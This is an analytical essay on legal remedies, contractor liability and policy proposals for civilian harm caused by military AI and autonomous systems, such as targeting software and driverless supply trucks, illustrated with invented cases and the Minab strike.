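A statutory provision published by govinfo requires the local military commander to determine that the recipient is "friendly to the United States" before a payment is made. The Foreign Claims Act must not already cover the loss, and an enemy must not have caused it. Even when these conditions are met, officials may choose not to pay. The first condition is particularly awkward after a misidentification, because the commander may belong to the same force that wrongly treated the victims as enemies.

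Lack of money is not the main obstacle to these payments. Congress has authorised $3 million a year for them. The Pentagon made 65 payments in 2019, according to The Intercept (2020), but reported none in 2020, one in 2021 and none in 2022, according to Just Security's *For Another Year, DoD Fails to Make Condolence Payments* (2024). The civilian-harm group CIVIC and others noted in a letter to the defense secretary that up to $3 million was still available for 2024, with another $3 million for 2025.

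The official record may be incomplete. The Pentagon told a Just Security writer that it had not sent Congress reports on ex gratia payments because it had not used the funding powers that required them. It could therefore have made some payments from other funds, but there is no sign that it did so on a large scale.

The sums are also small. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US paid $6,000 for each person killed. If the Pentagon spent a full year's $3 million on the 156 deaths counted by the Minab prosecutor, it would pay about $19,000 for each. Families in Iran would also have to meet the condition of being friendly to the United States.

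To receive compensation, a family must first persuade the military that its forces killed a civilian. Airwars estimated that the American-led coalition killed between 415 and 1,029 civilians in Syria in the first half of 2019, but the Pentagon acknowledged 21. Even an acknowledged death may not lead to payment. According to The Intercept, none of the 21 appeared to be reflected in the Pentagon's list of condolence payments. The Intercept (2024) also cites a 2018 strike in Somalia as a clear case of the military failing to pay, although instructions issued in December 2023 told the armed forces to express condolences and offer payments to next of kin.

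If the military classes everyone it kills as a legitimate target, it has nobody to compensate, and its recognition of civilian deaths is still disputed. In August 2026 the Pentagon sent Congress a report that counted no civilian deaths in its strikes on boats, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). One official called the report "sickening".

| Route | Truck: four people killed on a road | Drone: three people killed in a strike |
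|---|---|---|
| Suit against the US government | Fails because the deaths happened abroad | Fails for the same reason, and probably because of the combat exception |
| Foreign Claims Act | Likely to succeed, up to $100,000 or sometimes more | Barred as combat |
| NATO-style agreement | Likely to succeed under local law, unless the accident counts as war damage | Probably barred, though the host may pay from its own funds |
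| Condolence payment | Unnecessary if another scheme pays | Possible, but small, discretionary and rare |

Governments have reasons to treat combat differently. Even lawful strikes can kill many civilians, and an army could not run an ordinary claims process for every damaged house while fighting. Investigators may be unable to visit the site. Luke Hartig, a former White House counterterrorism official, told The Intercept that having troops on the ground in Afghanistan had made it easier to assess damage and pay people, but he did not accept the lack of troops elsewhere as a full excuse for paying nobody there.

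These reasons are weak in the drone case, because the army is in an ally's territory and its own video shows the car. They are also weaker for mistaken identity than for expected harm near a real military target. The army gained nothing from the strike, so it did not judge the three deaths acceptable in return for some military gain.

The truck's victims have a fairly good remedy, so Crootof overstates the problem in writing that neither international nor domestic law provides one for accidental civilian harm. But the claim is nearly true of accidents in combat, and it explains why Crootof supports a separate compensation scheme for wartime accidents.

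### The government contractor defence

A victim who cannot sue the government may sue the company that built the equipment. American courts have limited these suits since *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that federal law can override, or pre-empt, such a claim.

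To use this defence, the company must show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment conformed to them, and that the company warned the government about dangers it knew of and the government did not. The defence generally does not cover a stock model, or a defect that the specifications do not address. In the court's example, if the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet that specification and still obey a state law requiring a safety feature.

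Some lower courts then created a much broader protection. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), Iraqis who alleged abuse at Abu Ghraib prison sued two companies that had supplied interpreters and interrogators. The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed their claims, reasoning that nobody could sue a service contractor over its part in combatant activities if it was integrated into them under military command. The court relied on the tort act's exception for combatant activities, which by its terms protects only the government, but it thought the same federal interest should protect contractors.

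In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* (2026), the Supreme Court rejected this kind of blanket protection by six votes to three. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor, built a bomb inside Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, suffered brain injuries when he confronted Nayeb. An army investigation found Fluor primarily responsible. Fluor's staff had let Nayeb borrow tools he did not need and had failed to escort him on the base, where he went undetected for nearly an hour.

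Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that federal law did not block a suit over conduct that the government "neither ordered nor authorized". Federal law might still block a claim if a court can reasonably treat the company's act as the military's own decision. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) says the ruling replaced a categorical rule with an inquiry into the specific conduct.

The ruling allows Hencely's case to continue but does not establish that Fluor must pay. It also leaves *Boyle* in place, so a company that followed precise instructions keeps its defence. Lower courts will have to decide what to do when the military knew about a contractor's conduct and neither approved nor stopped it. The air-conditioner example suggests that the military's silence is not enough to protect the company.

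*Hencely* also makes Crootof's description of military contractors as "indemnified from product liability" look too broad. Under *Boyle*, their protection depends on what the government approved and what they disclosed.

### Suing over a faulty recognition model

These rules are harder to apply to the drone's software than to an escape hatch. A contract may set the model's required accuracy, but nobody specifies each pattern it learns from the training images. If the company chose those images and included too few cars with loaded roofs, the claim resembles the air-conditioner example. If the army instead specified the training data, or studied the 11% error rate and approved the model anyway, a court could treat the fault as part of a design that the government knowingly accepted.

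The result of a suit depends on what the victims' families blame the company for. The last two rows in this table use different facts to show when a suit would be stronger.

| Complaint about the company | Likely result |
|---|---|
| It removed the confidence scores from the display. | The defence is strong, because the army asked for this. |
| It trained the model on too few loaded cars. | The suit may proceed if the contract set only an accuracy target, but the army's approval of the tested model could defeat it. |
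| It failed to warn the army. | The claim fails, because the company reported both error rates. |
| Changed facts: it hid the 11% figure. | The *Boyle* defence fails, because the company did not warn the army of a danger it knew about. |
| Changed facts: its staff lowered the detection threshold against instructions. | *Hencely* helps the families, because the army did not authorise the change. |

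The closest precedent, *Koohi v. United States* (1992), favours the companies. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the government and the makers of the Aegis system. A federal appeals court in California dismissed both claims, reasoning that nobody owes a duty of care to people the military directs force against in wartime. *Hencely* makes such a broad rule harder to defend, but it concerned a company's supervision of workers on a base and did not decide whether families can sue over targeting software used in a strike.

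Even if the families avoided pre-emption, they would still have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the deaths. The company would point out that an analyst, a commander and an aircrew all had a chance to prevent the strike. It would ask for military records to support that argument, and the government might refuse to release them.

Foreign law could be another difficulty, since many American states apply the law of the place where the injury happened. In *Hencely*, Justice Alito warned that a court might have to apply Afghan law, whose civil code covers some basic questions of liability in a single sentence. The majority replied that American courts have long applied foreign law. The drone's victims would face the same issue, though their country's law might be clearer.

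The truck's maker also has a reasonable defence, because it told the army that its vehicle missed pedestrians at dusk and advised against driving near people then. If it had sold a standard driverless kit, it might be unable to rely on *Boyle*, but its warning would still help it under ordinary negligence law because the army ignored the advice. The claims scheme would probably pay the family sooner and more reliably than a lawsuit.

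### For and against immunity

Alito's main argument for immunity is that the Constitution leaves war to the federal government, so state juries should not judge decisions closely tied to combat. Fluor planned to blame the military, and Alito expected the company to challenge the decision to clear a former Taliban member to work on the base. The trial could therefore require commanders to testify and courts to handle sensitive documents about base security. A suit over targeting software could be more serious, because evidence about when the software fails would help an enemy.

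Alito also worried that a company might pay for the military's mistakes. Under South Carolina law, Fluor could owe all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the army shared the blame, because nobody can make the army pay. If a jury awarded $5 million and thought the army 80% responsible, the company could still owe the full $5 million. Contractors might then hesitate to follow urgent instructions or charge more for their work. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that they were likely to reconsider risk and pricing.

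Opponents argue that a company should pay for harm caused by its own negligence. The VFW (2026), an American veterans' organisation, welcomed *Hencely* because it lets injured soldiers seek redress from contractors. Higher prices may also be useful, because if a cheap model causes many wrongful deaths, a price that reflects its risks may encourage the army to buy a better one. Without liability, suppliers' main financial reason to prevent harm is the hope of winning another contract, which is a weak incentive when the customer has few alternatives.

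The majority in *Hencely* left it to Congress to create any wider immunity. Congress has already protected some contractors, including those in an atomic weapons testing programme. A court can also limit access to secret evidence without dismissing every claim in advance, though secrecy may still make some cases impossible to try.

The best argument for the *Boyle* defence is that it gives companies a reason to disclose faults. The drone's maker reported the 11% error rate, which the law should encourage, and it would be unfair to make the company pay for the army's decision to withhold that figure. But the government is also immune from suit, so the company's disclosure could leave the victims' families with nobody to sue.

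## Proposals to close the gaps

Some proposals would make an army test a system better before fielding it. Some would slow down or record its use. Others would make the state pay, or hold its officers accountable, after a death. Most proposals concern targeting and few mention unarmed supply vehicles, although several would suit them well.

### Testing before fielding

Assaad and Dorsey want armies to build targeting software the way they build other equipment that can kill people when it fails. Officials would identify the relevant legal duties while planning the system. Designers would make its outputs explainable and auditable, developers would test it against those duties, and operators would learn how it works and what they are responsible for. Companies would have to demonstrate compliance before an army bought the system, and the checks would continue through every update until it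 left service.

Assaad and Dorsey write about decision support and autonomous weapons, but they start from whether a failure could cause death or serious injury. That test also covers autonomous supply trucks, which every weapons review leaves out. The American safety standard MIL-STD-882E already applies the same test, so part of this proposal amounts to extending existing rules to new software.

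Exposing a large fault takes far fewer trials than showing that a truck is safe. If a truck misses 1.5% of pedestrians at dusk, 200 trials have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. If it stops for every pedestrian in a series of trials, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about three divided by the number of trials. To show a rate below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a miss. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours of driving, and dusk lasts less than an hour a day in most places. Engineers might have to repeat the trials after a software update.

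Assaad and Dorsey accept some developers' argument that traditional testing methods no longer fit systems this complex, but not that armies may skip testing. This seems right, but it leaves open how much testing is enough. Human Rights Watch asks states to develop common practices for testing, legal review and auditing, and to give priority to the uses that most endanger civilians. That would be a sensible way to divide the effort, as long as states count the danger from unarmed systems such as trucks, which can also kill civilians.

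Legal review could add a second check on targeting software, at least in states that interpret Article 36 broadly. Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, notes that some people want a binding international mechanism to review autonomous weapons, though the idea is still undeveloped. Yang also discusses the Arms Trade Treaty, which requires exporters to assess whether weapons might contribute to violations. It is unclear whether AI software counts as one of the "parts and components" the treaty covers, and an unarmed truck would almost certainly fall outside it.

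Human Rights Watch also wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It would last until states had safeguards in place, including reliable data, predictable systems and a pace that users can mentally cope with. The campaign group Article 36 makes a similar demand in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, and adds that people should be able to keep their personal data out of targeting systems. Such a right could restrain the companies that hold the data, but it is hard to see how a civilian would enforce it against an enemy's intelligence service.

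A moratorium would probably have saved the three people in the drone case, because the strike began with a software label. It would have done less for the school in Minab, where people appear to have created the wrong database entry. Armies could also dispute what "basis" means. If an analyst endorses every label, a government can say that the analyst's judgement was the basis. Few armies will stop using such software while their enemies continue, and a broad halt might also remove software that warns planners about civilians.

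### Checks during use

Assaad and Dorsey want targeting software to be auditable, and Article 36 wants its outputs to be traceable. In practice, both require keeping a log. For the drone, a useful log would contain the image, the label, the 61% score and how long the analyst looked. It would also show that the label reached the strike commander without any mention of software. The truck's log would show that the system classed four people as bushes and that the video link had been dead for 20 seconds.

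Logs are cheap compared with the systems they record, but the software is often opaque, so investigators might learn what it concluded without learning why. The army also controls the logs, and even a perfect record is no use to a family's lawyer if it stays classified. Nor can a log prevent a strike unless someone reads it beforehand.

Limits on the pace of strikes would act earlier. Armies are moving the other way. According to Human Rights Watch, Britain presented its prototype targeting system, Project ASGARD, as able to cut targeting from hours or days to minutes. One limit could tie the number of planned strikes to the staff available to check them. If each target needs half an hour from an analyst and half an hour from a lawyer, a headquarters with 40 of each working eight-hour shifts could check 640 targets a day. A commander who wanted to strike 1,000 on the first day of a war would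 have to start checking earlier, find more staff or strike fewer targets.

Such a limit would endanger troops under fire, because an enemy battery could keep firing during the delay. It makes more sense for strikes that can wait, including the one in the drone case and a strike on a school from a list drawn up years before. Even then, extra time helps only if someone uses it, and the strike commander in the drone case did not use the time available.

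A rule against stale data addresses Minab most directly. Each entry in a target database would expire after a set period, and the planning software would block the target's release until an analyst had compared the entry with a recent image. The workload looks manageable. Rechecking a hypothetical list of 20,000 targets once a year, at an hour each, would occupy about 12 full-time analysts.

The rule would have to be strict, because staff reportedly reviewed the Minab site several times without changing the entry, and CNN's sources described people ignoring alerts. A second analyst could repeat the comparison, and anyone who overrode the block could be required to sign for it. Some commanders would still sign 1,000 overrides in an afternoon, but investigators would know whom to question. Expiry dates would not have helped in the drone case, where a live image was mislabeled.

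Another proposal is to name an owner for every dataset and model. The Pentagon's 2020 data strategy already called for data stewards to provide accountability throughout the life of its data. An owner would have to know the error rates, pass them to users and make sure corrections in one program reached the others. In the drone case, the model's owner would have been responsible for putting the 11% figure in the manual. In 2019, the analyst who noticed the school could have reported it to the owner.

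However, target data passes between organisations, and an owner who cannot order the others to fix problems could be blamed for them but could do little about them. The proposal would work only if the owner could also withdraw the data, and commanders would resist giving an official in another agency that power during a war.

### Reporting and publishing what went wrong

Armies could learn more from near misses if someone collected reports of them, as civil aviation does. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for pilots and air traffic controllers to report safety problems. The American aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly, in exchange for information it would otherwise never receive.

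A mandatory reporting system should catch events like the truck's near miss. Had one been in place, engineers might have recognised the fault at dusk and learned that the truck was using a village road. For the drone, analysts could report every label they rejected, which would show the software's error rate in the places where the army used it.

Mandatory reporting is less reliable when reports can lead to punishment, because a supervisor who expects a court-martial will describe a near miss vaguely or leave it out. Protecting honest reports would encourage candour, but the protection should not cover an officer who knowingly breaks a safety limit or withhold evidence that a bereaved family needs. Separate safety and criminal inquiries would help, though the army would have to pay for both.

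Other proposals call for publication. Human Rights Watch wants immediate transparency about how armies use AI in applying force and how this affects civilians, and Article 36 wants states to disclose the harm. A stronger rule would set a deadline for releasing a redacted investigation report and have someone outside the chain of command decide what to withhold. Governments would object that disclosure might reveal intelligence sources or prejudice a trial. Those are good reasons to redact parts of a report, but weak reasons to withhold all of it. The US has published such a report on Kunduz, and Britain has published one on Watchkeeper.

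### War torts

Crootof proposed "war torts" for autonomous weapons in 2016, and in 2022 extended the idea to civilian harm in armed conflict generally. A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied with money. Under the later version, states would pay for civilian harm their forces caused, whether or not they had broken the laws of war. Trials for war crimes would continue separately.

The extension matters because neither the truck nor the drone is an autonomous weapon, so the 2016 version would not have helped either family. Under the later version, the drone's victims would not have to prove that the mistake was unreasonable or establish whose knowledge counts. The families in Minab could claim without showing that anyone was reckless. The truck's victims already have a fairly good claim under existing schemes, but war torts would protect them if the army argued that the accident resulted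 from combat.

States have accepted strict liability before. A 1972 treaty makes them liable, without proof of fault, for damage their space objects cause on the ground. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

Compensating victims of mistaken strikes would cost a large military very little relative to its budget. At $250,000 for each death, roughly what the US paid the families of Flight 655's Iranian victims, the 156 deaths in Minab would cost $39 million. That is about 0.003% of the $1.15 trillion that the House version of the American defence bill authorises for one year (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). If states also had to pay for lawful attacks, a war that killed 20,000 civilians would cost $5 billion at the same rate, excluding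 compensation for injuries and damage to houses.

Requiring states to pay for civilian harm could give them a useful incentive to spare civilians, but it may also lead them to refuse to join. An attacker would object that an enemy could raise the attacker's bill by hiding among civilians. Critics might add that a rich state could treat the payments as a fee for killing people. If a government denied having hit anyone, an independent fact-finder would have to investigate, and outsiders would need access to military evidence.

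A narrower scheme, covering only accidents and mistaken identity, would have a better chance of being adopted. In such cases the army gains no military advantage from the death, and the enemy usually has no part in it. The scheme would still cover both invented cases and Minab. But families would get nothing when a lawful strike on a real target killed their relatives, a serious omission if the aim is to help victims and not only to improve software.

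### A commander's duty to know

Paying victims would not establish who was at fault, so some lawyers want to widen criminal liability as well. In 2017 the American law professor Peter Margulies proposed requiring "dynamic diligence" from commanders who use autonomous weapons. They would have to arrange for technically trained people to supervise the weapon, reassess its performance regularly and restrict where and for how long it operates. A commander who failed to do this could be responsible for what the weapon did.

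Margulies wrote about weapons, but the duty could apply to any system whose errors can kill. A commander would have to learn the system's known limits, tell its users about them and stop using the system outside those limits. The purchasing office might be the first to breach such a rule, so the rule would need to cover officials who supply information as well as the officers who receive it.

Germany's code of crimes against international law offers a possible model for a lesser offence. It punishes commanders who intentionally or negligently fail to supervise a subordinate properly, with a maximum of three years in prison for negligence, so it does not treat a careless superior as a murderer. But the offence applies only if a subordinate has committed an international crime that the commander could have foreseen and prevented. To cover the drone case, a legislature would have to drop that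 condition and punish the failure to manage a dangerous tool.

Many soldiers and lawyers think punishing negligence in war is unjust. Officers act on poor information, often in fear, and a judge who knows how events turned out may think the danger was more obvious than it was. After the Second World War, an American tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. Imprisoning officers for every unreasonable belief would depart from that approach.

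Criminal liability also raises practical concerns. Officers who fear prosecution might hide mistakes or refuse to use software that would have saved civilians. Prosecutors might charge the analyst who used the software rather than the general who set the workload. A duty to "understand" a system is also too vague for a criminal court if even the system's makers cannot explain its outputs.

These objections are strongest against prison sentences for split-second decisions. They have less force when an official has weeks to read a test report. Ordinary criminal law already punishes some careless drivers who kill. The most workable version would be a military offence of breaching a specific duty, such as recording the system's limits before first use and obtaining approval to exceed them. This would simplify the case against the truck's battalion commander, but it would not cover the drone's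 strike commander, who did not know he was relying on software.

### The American defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included several of these ideas in its draft of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft's framework for autonomous weapons and military AI, which would require human supervision, a way to intervene or shut a system down, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The framework would also write the review in Directive 3000.09 into law and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

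The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The Republican majority accepted text that largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Senator Mark Kelly, another Democrat, added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

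The framework appears to reach further than Directive 3000.09 because it refers to military AI as well as weapons, but most of its duties concern "the use of force". Software that labels cars for a strike would plausibly fall under those duties. An autonomous truck carrying water would not, unless the repository accepted reports about any autonomous system. In that case, the repository might become the most useful part of the bill for logistics, since near misses on roads reveal dangers before anyone is killed.

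Other parts of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) might help with faulty data. One section is headed "Derived sourcing requirements for artificial intelligence outputs", which suggests linking an AI system's answers to their sources. If officers could see that a target recommendation rested on a ten-year-old entry, they would have a reason to check it. Another section, headed "Artificial intelligence functional bill of materials", suggests a list of the system's components. The bill also calls for a report on progress in carrying out the Pentagon's civilian harm instruction, and for an update to the Pentagon's data strategy, which would be a good place to require named owners and expiry dates.

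All of these proposals require staff. The committee would have the Pentagon's operational testing office ensure that the systems perform as expected in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The cut would leave the office with far fewer people to do the additional work.

The committee's text was also far from becoming law. The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212. In the Senate, a vote to open debate failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the committee's draft. A week later, *Congress Should Put Commonsense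 Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) still urged Congress to include strong safeguards. The two chambers must agree on one text, so negotiators could weaken or drop any of these provisions.

### International talks

The UN is the widest forum. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. A later resolution led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, for which Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing. The phrase "AI in the military domain" is broad enough to include logistics and maintenance as well as targeting, so it covers both invented cases. But the exchanges are not binding, and the most active campaigners concentrate on strikes. Yang's list of key scenarios covers autonomous weapons, cyber operations, influence operations and decision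 support, but not driverless vehicles.

The talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, are further advanced and much narrower. A group of government experts has been working on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons, with the treaty's Review Conference in late 2026 as its deadline. The advocacy group Article 36 urged states to use the conference to start negotiating a legal instrument. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

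Whatever the conference decides, rules for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would not cover the truck, the drone's software or an old database. Blanchard and Bruun point out that these talks have not treated AI as an essential feature of an autonomous weapon, and that some people consider landmines autonomous weapons. The talks can therefore cover a device with no software but exclude a program that nominates 1,000 targets.

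Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways for states to deal with targeting software. States could add it to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, create a new process for it, or take no specific approach. The first option would draw on diplomats' long experience of debating human control, but a wider agenda would make consensus even harder. A new process could concentrate on problems such as automation bias, but it would have to start again with the same divided governments. Blanchard and Bruun think any of the three is defensible and recommend that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed. All three options concern targeting, so none would address responsibility for harm caused by supply vehicles.

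The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits also cover military AI in general, including systems that are not weapons. The third summit was in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. About 60 countries, including the United States, had backed the document from the previous summit, held in Seoul in 2024. The declarations are voluntary, and Human Rights Watch complains that the abstract language of "responsibility" in such documents can obscure duties states already have.

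### The case for existing law

Yang reports little opposition to the view that existing international law applies to military AI, but governments disagree about whether it is enough. Russia, Britain and the United States have argued in the conventional weapons talks that humanitarian law is already adequate for autonomous weapons and that a new treaty is unnecessary. American officials make a related point about targeting software, stressing that humans keep the final decision.

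The argument has merit because the duty to verify a target is the same whether an officer uses a paper map or a language model, and rules written for one technology can become obsolete before enough states ratify them. Minab partly supports this view. If planners ignored warnings about old intelligence, they already had a legal duty to do better and might have violated a new treaty too. Governments that reject new law can still test their software, publish investigations and pay victims.

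The claim that existing law is enough is much weaker for systems that are not weapons, because the laws of war do not specify how well a truck must detect pedestrians, who must disclose a system's error rate or when an entry on a target list expires. Armies can fill those gaps with their own regulations more quickly than a treaty would. However, a government can withdraw such rules just as quickly, as the White House did with its AI framework in June 2026.

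### The proposals applied to the cases

The table describes each proposal as if an army had adopted it and mostly followed it. The last three rows cover the measures now before lawmakers and diplomats.

| Proposal | Supply truck | Surveillance drone | A failure like Minab | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing based on danger, armed or not | Exposes the fault at dusk and supports the case for a fix | Puts the 11% error rate in front of the approving official | Could reveal that corrections do not reach the target database | Commanders may ignore the limits |
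| Moratorium on AI as a basis for targeting | No effect | Probably prevents the strike | Little effect on an entry that people created | Accidents and human error |
| Logs | Show what the truck detected and when the link failed | Show the hidden score and the missing checks | Show who saw or dismissed a warning | Families may never see them |
| Limits on pace | No effect | Little effect, since the commander already had time | Give planners time to recheck | People may not use the time |
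| Expiry dates for target data | No effect | No effect, because the image was live | Block the strike until someone checks a recent image | Recent entries that are wrong |
| Named owner for data and models | Makes someone pass on the test results | Makes someone correct the manual | Gives the analyst's 2019 note a recipient | Owners may lack authority over other agencies |
| Mandatory incident reports | Bring the near miss to the engineers | Reveal the error rate in the field | Help only if staff report bad entries before a strike | The first death may come without a near miss |
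| Published investigations | Tell the family what the army knew | Reveal that the label came from software | End the long wait for findings | Compensation and punishment |
| War torts, in the wider version | Pay even if the army calls the accident combat | Pay without proof of fault | Pay without proof of recklessness | Individual blame, and states that refuse to join |
| Criminal duty to know a system's limits | Strengthens the case against the battalion commander | Reaches the purchasing official only if the duty covers suppliers of information | May reach officials who bypassed known safeguards | Honest mistakes by people whom nobody warned |
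| Senate committee's draft bill | Perhaps near-miss reports, but little else | Probably requires supervision and records | May help trace a recommendation to its source | Compensation, and whether Congress keeps the text |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | No effect | No effect | No effect | All three cases |
| UN exchanges and REAIM | Within the subject, but no binding duty | Within the subject, but no binding duty | Covers AI's part, but no binding duty | Enforcement |
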